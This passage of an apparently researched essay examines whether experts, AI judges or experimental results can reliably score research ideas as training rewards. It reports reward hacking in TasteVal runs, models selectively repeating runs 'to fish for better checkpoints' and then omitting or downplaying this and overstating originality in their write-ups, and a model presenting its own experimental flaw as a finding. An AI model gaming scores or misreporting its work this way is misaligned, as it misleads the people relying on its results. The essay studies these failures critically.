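| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell by between one and two points on all four measures, while the human ideas' scores fell only on the overall measure. The difference between these declines was statistically significant on every measure. The human ideas ended with higher scores, but with so few projects, that lead could be due to chance.

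Reviewers in the first study had often assumed that the experiments would succeed. One wrote that the value of an idea was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out" but still had to score it. Reviewers who saw the results noticed missing comparisons and high running costs that almost nobody had mentioned before. One AI proposal was praised for planning to have native speakers judge the output, but the researcher who carried it out used a language model instead, and a reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Six AI ideas had a planned human evaluation replaced in this way, but excluding them did not change the result.

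The scores before and after were also barely correlated. For the overall score, the correlation was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. But 19 human ideas are too few to rule out a true correlation of 0.5, and noise in both sets of scores pulls the correlation towards zero. The study suggests that a handful of quick ratings is a poor basis for choosing between untried ideas, but it doesn't show that experts can't judge them.

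The fall in the AI ideas' scores is more worrying for training than the noise, because it suggests that reviewers shared an error that averaging their scores would not remove. They had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones by about 1.3 points overall and 1.8 for effectiveness. A system rewarded according to the first set of scores would have learned to write more ideas like the AI ones, which turned out no better than the human ones and possibly worse. The later scores are human judgments too, but for effectiveness, reviewers judged whether the method had beaten existing methods in the experiments, which is close to a question of fact.

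### The same judge three weeks later

Some of the disagreement between experts comes from inconsistency within each expert. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate ideas in their own fields in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. The researchers weren't warned that one human-written idea would appear in both rounds. Their ratings of that idea had a reliability of 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone gave the same score twice. On a scale from 0 to 10, one person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that the person's opinion had changed.

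This looks more like noise than drift, despite the paper's title. The average rating rose by 0.44 points, which could easily be chance, and the researchers gave about the same relative weight to originality, clarity and other qualities in both rounds.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted an AI evaluator to the first round of ratings and had it choose the AI-written ideas for the second. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones, but the researchers also rated the repeated idea more generously than before. Correcting for this turned the gain into a loss of 0.16 points, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that the improvement had been temporary. The uncertainty around the corrected figure runs from a loss of 0.77 to a gain of 0.45, though, so the tuning may have helped a little. Repeating an idea was still a good precaution, since without it a developer could easily mistake more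 lenient judges for better ideas.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had started from opposite views, set out when expert intuition deserves trust. Klein had studied fire commanders, who often recognise the right action without comparing options. Kahneman had assessed officer candidates for the Israeli army and found that his team's confident predictions were close to worthless. They agreed that intuition becomes reliable when the environment is regular enough for visible cues to go with particular outcomes, and when the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess meets both conditions, while picking individual stocks does not. Experts feel confident in either case, so their confidence doesn't show whether their intuition is reliable.

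Parts of research meet these conditions fairly well. A researcher who trains small models may find out within hours whether a change helped, and can do this hundreds of times a year. Such a person probably develops some sense of which experiments are worth running. Choosing a research direction is much more like picking stocks. Someone may make a dozen such choices in a career. The results come years later and depend partly on luck and the skill of collaborators, and nobody sees what the rejected directions would have produced.

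Reviewing offers even less feedback, because a reviewer who turns down an excellent paper may never hear about it. AI-written proposals may also make one of reviewers' usual cues less reliable. When a person proposes a detailed and ambitious evaluation, it suggests that they know the area and expect to do the work. A language model can easily write such a plan for any idea. One AI proposal that Si and colleagues tested included a plan to use a dataset that does not exist. Reliance on this cue could explain why reviewers overrated the AI ideas, although the study did not test that explanation.

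If that explanation is right, the error might shrink with practice. Experts who rated proposals and then saw each one's results a few months later would learn under much better conditions than today's reviewers.

### More papers than reviewers can read

Expert review is limited by how much reviewers can read as well as by their accuracy, as theoretical computer science found in 2026. Papers in the field consist largely of proofs, so they should be easier to judge than most research. But STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. STOC, one of the field's main conferences, received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years and considered 1,200 to 1,600 a reasonable guess for 2027. Its published list contains 1,665. If every paper needs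 three readers, each of the 99 committee members would have about 50 papers to read, compared with about 24 when there were 800 submissions, though outside reviewers take on some of the work.

The committee responded with rules that it calls experiments. Each author may submit at most five papers, and submissions are public and carry the authors' names. STOC also lets reviewers use language models if the authors consent, but holds the reviewers responsible for what they write. Every submission needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the talk should reflect the authors' own understanding, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

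That rule replaces judging the work with judging the person presenting it, which takes less effort. It makes sense for a conference, where researchers also come to learn from each other. It would be risky as a training reward, since the quality of the explanation could cause an important proof to fail or a trivial one to pass.

The problem is larger in machine learning. STOC's document puts submissions to ICLR 2027 at 60,000, three times as many as the year before. Large conferences rely on authors to review each other's work, but ICLR found that about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. Such submissions increase the number of papers per reviewer.

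A developer training a system on expert ratings would face the same shortage. Reviewers in the first study by Si and colleagues took about 32 minutes per idea and earned $25 per review. At those rates, four reviews for each of 10,000 proposals would cost $1 million, which a large AI company could easily afford, but they would also take about 21,000 hours of experts' time, more than ten years of full-time work for one person. Even 10,000 proposals is a small number for reinforcement learning.

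## Can AI models judge research as well as they produce it?

A language model can read 10,000 proposals far faster and more cheaply than experts can, so it would be an attractive judge if it judged well. How well models judge research also bears on premise 2, because if recognising good research takes about as much ability as producing it, models that have become better at doing research should also have become better at judging it.

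Models have improved at parts of doing research. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) found that the model that was best at choosing experiments for a set problem needed less than half as much computing power as the best human experts to get the same result. The nearest equivalent for judging research is TASTE, the collection of AI safety proposals that experienced researchers scored from 1 to 5.

### How TASTE works

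Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for a fellowship programme. With help from Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, they turned these into 45 research questions. Opus 4.6 then wrote new proposals, and the team kept three for each question, or 135 in all.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first scored alone and stated how confident they were, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, so that discussion within a pair could not inflate the agreement.

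| Stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Discussion alone left overall agreement close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement was clear only for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion, and there were just 65 such comparisons.

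Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and sorted the disagreements by cause. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 6% both found the text confusing, and in 5% it was unclear how far the proposal answered its question. In 9%, one researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. The remaining 19% had other causes.

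Closer reading would remove many of the slips, and experiments could settle many of the factual disagreements, but no experiment can determine how we should weigh importance against feasibility. On these figures, differences in values explain about a fifth of the disagreement between experts, less than one might expect if research taste were mostly a matter of what people care about.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. They limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166. That left 92 pairs. They estimate human accuracy at 77%, the rate at which scores from the other discussion pair matched the labels. They also give a more conventional estimate of 83%, but it covers only the 50 pairs in which another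 researcher had scored both proposals.

Each label is one confident researcher's preference, and nobody knows which projects would have succeeded, so a model could lose marks for choosing the proposal that would have worked out better.

### How the models did

Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models tested, at 60%. The other 18 scored from about 41% upwards, and none was distinguishable from guessing. They included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of practical work.

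Even 60% is weak evidence of any ability to judge. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%, and the best of 19 independent guessers would be expected to score about 60%. However, Fable 5's score rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning setting to 60% at the highest. When it had to score proposals one at a time, longer reasoning raised its score from 46% to 58%. No other model improved in both formats. Longer reasoning doesn't make guesses better, so Fable 5 probably has some real ability, although a 12-point difference on so few pairs is not conclusive.

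Label noise doesn't explain the gap between models and people. Suppose most researchers would settle on the same answer, and each researcher matches it at the same rate and errs independently. Agreement of 77% between researchers then means that each matches the shared answer about 87% of the time. A judge that always gave the shared answer would score about 87% on TASTE, and a judge that scores 60% would give it only about 64% of the time.

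Swapping the order of the two proposals changed the probability that a model gave to one of them by up to 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders, but the more order-sensitive models still tended to score lower, perhaps because they had little ability to assess the content.

A second bias concerned the question that each proposal was meant to answer. Researchers and models were both instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. But when two proposals answered the same question, the question drove 42% of the models' justifications, compared with 5% when the proposals answered different ones. Fable 5 judged 69% of the 74 pairs with different questions correctly, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the remaining 18 right, worse than guessing. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by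 17 percentage points.

This kind of error would be harmful in training because it is always in the same direction. A judge with this bias would reward a proposal for sticking closely to the question, even if a better project would have started by changing the question.

Part of the difficulty seems to be knowing what the researchers wanted. In a separate comparison, Fable 5 scored 46% with no guidance and 60% with the researchers' scoring instructions. Adding examples of researchers' past choices raised the score of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, from 59% to 66%, but lowered Opus 5's from 51% to 41%. Models given examples often relied on shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher tended to like.

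TASTE may also underrate AI judges because an AI judge had already filtered the proposals. Opus 4.6 produced about 80 candidates for each question, and graders built on the same model then picked the best in several rounds. This would have removed many of the proposals that the model could recognise as poor. The remaining differences in quality were more likely to be ones it couldn't detect, and other models may miss similar ones. A random sample of AI-written proposals would probably have been easier for models to judge, and perhaps for people too.

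### Better designs, but not better questions

Models have not improved equally at all the skills involved in producing research. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, separated two of these skills with a test they call SnyderBench. They asked 19 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics, each pairing an important question with a design that could answer it. The models saw summaries of 22 papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political economist and one of Hall's former advisers, as examples of good taste. Each model made 15 attempts, which gave more than 260 usable proposals in total.

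AI graders and PhD candidates in American politics then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's papers, without knowing which were which. They gave separate judgments on which design would answer its question more convincingly and which study would teach more about something important if nobody yet knew the answers.

Graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time. Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that had not, although such states usually differ in many other ways. From January 2026, almost all leading new models beat Snyder's published designs. They had begun to look for natural experiments, in which something close to chance divides similar people or places into groups, such as districts where a party barely won and districts where it barely lost.

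But graders mostly found the models' questions less valuable than Snyder's. This result is harder to interpret, because the human graders did not consistently agree about the quality of questions. Graders can prefer Snyder's questions overall and still often disagree about individual pairs. For example, if two graders each pick Snyder's question in a random 65% of pairs, Snyder clearly wins overall, but the graders agree on only 54.5% of pairs. A developer could learn almost nothing from such graders about which of the AI questions are better.

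Hall and Myers suggest that people may value a research question partly because a human asked it, whatever its objective worth. Blind grading makes this less plausible, since graders would first have to guess which question a human had asked. The graders may have found clues in the style, though.

The comparison of designs also has weaknesses. Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, and methods have improved since. Snyder also had to make his designs work with real data, while the models only had to describe theirs. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, researchers carried out AI plans and found that human reviewers had overrated them.

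In two other studies, models did better at broad directions than at details. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals, based on the literature available in 2025, with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models matched the communities' broad directions but fell far behind in their concrete approaches. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, found that models could suggest promising directions but struggled to turn them into feasible experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of the tested models' output so tightly that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

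That mistake suggests one reason the results differ. SnyderBench tested designs on paper, where a badly chosen limit might never be noticed, while Epoch's pilot had to be run. So models may be good at describing a sound study but less good at the part of judging research that involves noticing when a real study has gone wrong.

### Can models recognise a new idea?

Novelty should be one of the easier things for a model to judge, since it depends largely on what others have already published and models are trained on an enormous amount of text. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six OpenAI and Anthropic models judge novelty, using public reviews from the ICLR 2026 conference.

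The novel ideas came from accepted papers with scores in the top tenth of their area, where most reviewers praised the originality and none disputed it. The less novel ideas came from rejected papers in the bottom tenth, where most reviewers disputed the originality and none praised it. Sternlicht and colleagues built a second set of less novel ideas by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, for a novel idea in one attempt without access to literature. They assumed these were less novel than the best human ideas. To check this, they had a computer science professor compare 30 pairs without knowing the sources, including 25 that the strongest AI judge had got wrong. The professor chose the human idea every time.

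Because the test uses ideas from opposite extremes of originality, a competent judge should get nearly all of them right. The models were scored out of 100 on a measure that balances accuracy on novel and unoriginal ideas. When judging human-written ideas one at a time, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81 and the other five models scored between 61 and 75. Opus 4.6 reached 89 when AI wrote the unoriginal ideas, so at least one model can do the task fairly well.

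In these scores, whether newer models appear to judge better depends on one instruction in the prompt. When the prompt warned against giving credit for trivial contributions, GPT-5.1 scored 75 on the human ideas, while the later GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 scored 64 and 67. When Sternlicht and colleagues removed the warning, the scores became 69, 72 and 77, so the newest model did best.

Comparing two ideas at a time gave steadier verdicts than judging one at a time, but only when people had written both ideas. One version of the prompt included a sentence saying that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, and the judge had to pick the novel one. Deleting that sentence lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 points on pairs with an AI-written idea and changed its verdict on 55.8% of them. Some of this may come from ties, which counted as mistakes, but a judge that can't choose is also of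 little use for training. On pairs with only human-written ideas, the same deletion lowered accuracy by only about 7 points for GPT-5.4 and about 21 for Opus 4.6. A developer who tested both models only on human-written ideas would therefore have wrongly picked GPT-5.4 as the steadier judge of AI ideas.

More reasoning and access to earlier papers made little difference. Reducing the reasoning effort lowered scores by at most 7 points, and some models did better with less. Related papers helped some judges but misled others. One model correctly judged a combination of two concepts to be novel, but after reading separate papers on each concept, it dismissed the idea as a simple combination of existing parts. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer and stronger model that could search the literature without limit, scored 78 on the set with AI-written ideas, which was 11 points lower than Opus 4.6, and cost ten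 times as much.

This instability also affects claims that AI systems are getting better at producing ideas, because developers often use AI judges to show that a new system's ideas are more novel. When Sternlicht and colleagues compared ideas from stronger and weaker models in the same family, changing only the judge's prompt reversed between a quarter and a third of the verdicts on average.

Models may judge novelty poorly partly because they don't use information they already have. According to *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026), models write plausible arguments about novelty but then give verdicts that don't follow from them. The paper's method estimates novelty from a model's internal activity as it reasons, then uses that estimate to guide the final answer. This improved judgments by 22.3% on average over strong alternatives.

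### Judging their own work

A training system might have one model both write proposals and score them. That model may miss flaws in its own work, as GPT-6 Astra did when it mistook the flaw in its pilot experiment for a discovery. Even the leading models' work still needs checking. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of general benchmarks.

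Such blind spots are likely wherever judging and producing draw on the same knowledge. For example, Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphic style, and it still drew a chart too cluttered to communicate well. If a model lacks the knowledge to avoid such clutter, it will probably also fail to detect it when judging the chart. Its errors as a judge would then match its errors as a producer, so averaging many of its own reviews would not remove them.

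Scoring separate qualities instead of asking for one verdict helps show what kinds of mistakes AI judges make. The Unjournal, an organisation that pays experts to review social science research, has such scores. In *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research*, Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang (2025) set out to have GPT-5 Pro evaluate 59 papers that already had human reviews. The model would rate each paper, with an estimate of its uncertainty, on the same criteria the human experts used, including strength of evidence, rigour, clarity and relevance to global priorities.

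The October 2025 plan reports no comparison results, but its design could help explain why a model disagrees with experts. If the model matched experts on rigour but not on relevance to global priorities, the problem would probably be its values or its knowledge of what people need. If it also failed to match them on rigour, it would probably lack skill. The plan includes a second round on papers whose human reviews aren't public yet, because GPT-5 Pro may have seen the existing reviews during training. Reinstein and colleagues mention two earlier studies in which language models showed signs of favouring papers from well-known institutions, so a model judging research should probably not see who wrote it.

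### Why does judging lag behind?

Taken at face value, these results are a problem for both sides of the dispute over premise 2. The models chose experiments better than experts did but judged proposals worse. If judging took about as much ability as producing, they should have judged proposals about as well as experts, and even better if judging were much easier, as Christiano holds.

However, the tests gave the models different evidence. In TasteVal, a model sees the result of each experiment before it chooses the next, so it can recover from a poor choice. In TASTE, it sees only two proposals. A fairer test of premise 2 would have the same models produce and judge the same kind of work with the same information. TASTE comes closest, since Opus 4.6 both wrote the proposals and took the test, scoring no better than chance. But Opus 4.6 also did the filtering, which skews even this comparison.

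Another possibility is that the models are judging well by standards that differ from the researchers'. Experts certainly differ among themselves. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to compare research proposals, and two of them made opposite choices on some of the same pairs. Fan and colleagues explain such conflicts by separating what a proposal is like from how much a researcher values each quality. An AI system scores every proposal on six criteria, such as novelty, generality and depth. In the simplest version, a researcher's preference for *A* over *B* is then

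$$U = \sum_{k=1}^{6} w_k\,\bigl(s_k(A)-s_k(B)\bigr),$$

where *s<sub>k</sub>* is a proposal's score on criterion *k*, *w<sub>k</sub>* is the weight that the researcher gives it, and the researcher picks *A* if *U* is positive. Suppose *A* is one point more novel and *B* is one point more general. A researcher who cares twice as much about novelty picks *A*, and one who cares twice as much about generality picks *B*. Neither has made a mistake about the proposals.

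The full system adds rules for special cases and learns from 15 of each researcher's choices. It was tested on ten new pairs per researcher. A prediction counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the pair was reversed, and choices made with more confidence counted for more. The system scored 0.693, compared with 0.481 for the same language model working from a written profile of the researcher. But a version that ignored the individual's choices and used the same weights and rules for everyone scored 0.680. Learning each researcher's taste therefore added the equivalent of about one more correct answer across the 70 test pairs.

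So the seven researchers differ, but most of what the system could predict was common to all of them. The shared weights and rules came from a panel of AI models that had seen later evidence, such as results and the community's response. AI judges with hindsight therefore agreed fairly often with human experts who lacked it, which would be surprising if models had a very different idea of good research.

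The instability of AI judges is a stronger reason to doubt that they have a defensible standard of their own. A person with unusual but coherent taste would choose the same proposal whichever came first, and small changes in the question's wording would rarely change that choice. The models in TASTE and in Sternlicht and colleagues' study were often inconsistent in these ways, even though a proposal's position has no bearing on its merit.

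A more serious concern is that TASTE's labels come from only ten people, drawn from one fellowship and one research centre, who sometimes rated proposals outside their specialities. Another ten might have chosen differently. But models also do poorly when tested against the ratings of a much larger group. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) collected ratings from 6,749 scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, who judged AI-generated ideas that built on their own recent papers. Existing AI judges agreed only weakly with these ratings, and telling a model to act as a scientist or giving it related literature barely helped.

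Training helped much more. Evans used the ratings to train a reward model based on Qwen3-14B, an open model far smaller than the leading ones. The reward model beat the best existing models by up to 27% and agreed with the scientists' ratings about as closely as human peer reviewers agree with each other. A model this small could hardly compete with the leading ones at doing research, so the leading models probably lacked practice at judging, or knowledge of what scientists want, more than general ability. This is evidence against premise 2, at least when the evaluator only needs to judge as well as a typical reviewer.

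It is less encouraging about premise 4, because the scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own and cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new. A reward model that predicts their ratings well will reproduce those preferences, and a system trained to score highly with it would probably learn to propose safe ideas close to its readers' existing work.

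## Can experimental results replace a judge?

A developer who doesn't trust reviewers could run the proposed experiments and reward whatever worked. The score would then not reflect anyone's preference for safe or familiar ideas. This is the strongest reply to premise 1, that the qualities of good research have no easy, exact check at training time. The most direct test of this idea is TasteVal, which Sherburn and Oliver Jaffe released in October 2026. They built it to measure models rather than train them, but a developer could use the same scores as rewards.

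### How TasteVal scores a researcher

TasteVal divides each project between two roles. A Researcher, which can be a person or a model, decides which experiments to run and what the results mean. A Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs each experiment exactly as described and reports the numbers without interpreting them. The Coder isn't told whether the Researcher is human. If a description leaves out something important, the Researcher has to complete it, so the Coder never makes research decisions. Because every Researcher works with the same Coder, differences in the final scores should come mostly from the choice of experiments.

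The 8 tasks are all typical of AI development, and the Researcher gets 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip. Sherburn and Jaffe keep the tasks secret so that no model can train on them, but they published an unused example. In it, the Researcher picks 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text from a pool of about 5 billion, taken from unfiltered web pages in nine languages. The Coder then trains a small language model on the selection, and the score is how well that model predicts new text, averaged over the languages.

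The pool has 1.2 billion tokens of German but only 12 million of Zulu. If every language gets an equal share, the model will train on each Zulu page four or five times, including the spam. The Researcher might first test a different split, a spam filter or less repetition, but 40 hours isn't enough to try everything.

For comparison, Sherburn and Jaffe recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task after 4 to 16 hours of paid reading on the subject, using the same Coder and budget as the models. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline, which is a demanding standard because a model's result is an average over six attempts.

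The main measure is the compute multiplier:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{GPU hours the expert needed to reach score } s}{\text{GPU hours the model needed to reach score } s}$$

Here *s* is the final score of whichever run ended lower. Suppose the expert finishes with a score of 1.0 after the full 40 hours, while the model passes 1.0 at hour 20 and finishes at 1.5. The comparison uses the expert's 1.0, so the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, has a multiplier of 0.07, which means the experts needed an estimated 7% of the budget, or less than three hours, to match o1's final score after 40 hours.

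The evaluator is a short program that usually runs in less than ten minutes. It has no research ability, yet it can rank the experimental choices of leading experts. So for this part of research taste, the evaluator can be far less capable than the researcher.

### How the models did

Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 1.7 and 1.6, but their intervals include 1, so they may be no better than the experts. An average run cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, mostly because of salaries.

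The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled about every 3.0 months since then (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). Final scores show no such acceleration. Their distance above a deliberately weak baseline has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023. Opus 5.5 finished only 14% further above that baseline than the experts did.

These two trends are compatible because improvements usually get harder to find. If the last tenth of an expert's progress took half of the budget, a model only slightly better could reach the same score in half the time. The figure of 2.3 is therefore a saving in computing time, not a sign that the model's results were 2.3 times as good.

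Models were also worse than the experts at deciding whether a result means anything, which is part of research taste. In the transcripts Sherburn and Jaffe reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. A reward based on the final score would discourage this failure to repeat experiments only indirectly, through the computing time the model wastes on false improvements.

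Sherburn and Jaffe also checked for reward hacking, which is getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. An AI auditor with access to all transcripts and logs examined every submission, and people confirmed each violation it reported. The auditor found none in the official submissions of Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.0 at its highest setting. For some older models, up to 10% of runs had a violation. The most common violation was training on data that the Researcher was supposed to use only for checking progress.

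The clean result is encouraging, but it may not carry over to training. Sherburn and Jaffe attribute it partly to carefully written prompts and tasks. In about half of the 16 Fable 5.1 runs they checked for reasoning about graders, the model also discussed how a grader might view its work and then chose the stricter reading of the rules. None of these models had been trained for thousands of rounds on TasteVal scores. Such training would reward any loophole the auditor missed.

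Training on such scores would be expensive but possible. At Opus 5.5's average cost, 10,000 attempts would require about $2.8 million and 400,000 hours of H100 time. That is only about three times the cost of expert reviews for as many proposals. But the median attempt took two days and produced one final score from about two dozen experiments, so the training algorithm would have to determine which of those experiments were good choices.

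### Predicting results without running the experiments

Predicting experimental results would be much faster for a model than waiting for them. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested whether a model can tell which of two research ideas with the same goal will work better. The ideas might be two methods of tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules, and the better method is the one that succeeds more often on a set of benchmarks.

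They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of about 6,000 such pairs and let it look up related papers. The trained model picked the winner in 77% of new pairs. On a smaller set of pairs about language software, it scored 64.4% and human experts scored 48.9%, which is no better than guessing. Leading models of the time that had not been trained on outcomes, such as OpenAI's o3, also did no better than guessing.

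The experts' failure is consistent with Si and colleagues' finding that reviewers' scores for untried ideas barely correlated with scores for the finished projects. The system's accuracy fell to 63.6% on unpublished ideas, which are closer to what a developer would want to judge. That accuracy is still useful, because choosing the best of 16 ideas with it gives an idea at about the 77th percentile, by the same calculation as for the other imperfect judges.

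*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) extends this approach to 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 public leaderboards. It uses models with 8 billion parameters, which take little compute to run. Some are trained to name only the winner, and others are trained in two stages to reason about the ideas first.

TasteVal includes a harder version of the test, in which a model has to predict an experiment's actual score. The model sees the task, the experiment's description and the earlier results from the same run. Sherburn and Jaffe collected 1,173 experiments and divided each prediction error by the typical change between earlier scores in that run. Predicting that the score won't change gives an average error of 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, because repeating an experiment doesn't give exactly the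 same score. The best models' average error is about halfway between those two figures. Unlike the 2025 system, these models had no special training for the task, but they could learn from the earlier results.

Prediction seems to be connected with choosing well. When Sherburn and Jaffe made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping early before it ran an experiment. Its multiplier rose from 1.3 to 2.1, although on the tasks where they directly compared the two versions, the difference could have been due to chance.

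A predictor of this kind is a reward model trained on results instead of preferences. A system that trained against it for long enough would find ideas that it overrates. But the developer could run some of the top-rated ideas, see which fail, and add the results to the predictor's training data. By contrast, asking more reviewers doesn't correct a reward model that has learned mistakes the reviewers share.

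### An open problem with a fixed metric

The tasks in TasteVal are new but modest. Anthropic has tried the same approach on an open problem in alignment research, training a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe AI agents that propose ideas, run experiments and build on the results without human help.

Their metric is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

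$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{student's score with correct answers} - \text{teacher's score}}$$

The student is the strong model. Suppose the weak teacher scores 60%, and the student would score 80% if it learned from correct answers. If the student instead learns from the teacher and scores 70%, it has recovered half of the gap, so the PGR is 0.5.

According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent seven days on four of the most promising earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents started from there and reached 0.97 after another five days. In the example above, those PGRs would correspond to student scores of about 65% and 79%. The agents cost about $18,000 in total.

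The comparison with people is uneven because the agents worked a total of 800 hours, more than two people could work in a week. But the agents found methods that did much better than the humans' on the chosen measure, and no reviewer had to decide whether the ideas looked promising.

The metric worked so well because the problem was a stand-in for a harder one. Calculating a PGR requires the correct answers, but researchers study weak teachers because people may one day have to train systems on questions whose answers nobody knows. Even a PGR close to 1 can't show whether a method that works with a small model and known answers will also work in that situation, so somebody has to judge that.

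Anthropic used similar agents in August 2026 to correct one alignment failure at a time, such as deception or vulnerability to jailbreaks. Its researchers thought this work relatively safe to automate, unlike the hard-to-supervise tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues, because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" determines whether a correction works. The benchmark does remove human judgment from the scoring, but people wrote it. If they missed some form of deception, the agents have no incentive to correct it, and the results will look just as good.

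### Projects that people judged as a whole

The results are different when people judge an entire piece of research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing for each question. Those researchers then graded the agents' work and rejected both projects, although the agents had done all the engineering without help.

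Two projects is a very small sample, and someone who has spent months on a question may undervalue a different answer to it. It would help to know how the same authors would have graded another human team. Even so, they knew the subject far better than an ordinary conference reviewer, and the agents didn't fail at programming, which is what automatic tests measure best.

Epoch AI's test falls between a fixed metric and a human verdict. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes giving two models 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a new way of training a language model after its initial training. The standard of comparison was a recent method, invented by humans, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen that method or had internet access.

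On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But Sol seemed to have copied existing techniques, and its method made training much slower. Comparing the methods after similar amounts of time, and leaving out improvements that didn't count, reduced the figure to 15%. Claude Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by luck. If a method has no effect and a model runs it 16 times, the best run will on average be 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The transcripts show that both models recognised that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", then mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol's write-up didn't mention them. Both write-ups also made the methods seem more original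 than they were.

An automatic reward could exclude the lucky runs by retesting the final method with fresh random numbers, and it could penalise slow training. Recognising an old technique under a new name is harder to automate, and Epoch's researchers had to check each result themselves. But the numbers alone were enough to establish the most important fact, that both models fell far short of the human invention. The study covers only one invention, so other problems may turn out differently.

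Knowing the human method helped less than one might expect. GPT-6 Astra, a later model that had probably seen the method in training, got the highest score by partly rebuilding it, but still didn't match the original. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but gave up after several bad results.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found a similar division in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that the length of tasks models can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person, is doubling about every 3.6 months. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week (Hamza Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026).

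METR also included tasks that need more judgment. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks, so the gap may not last.

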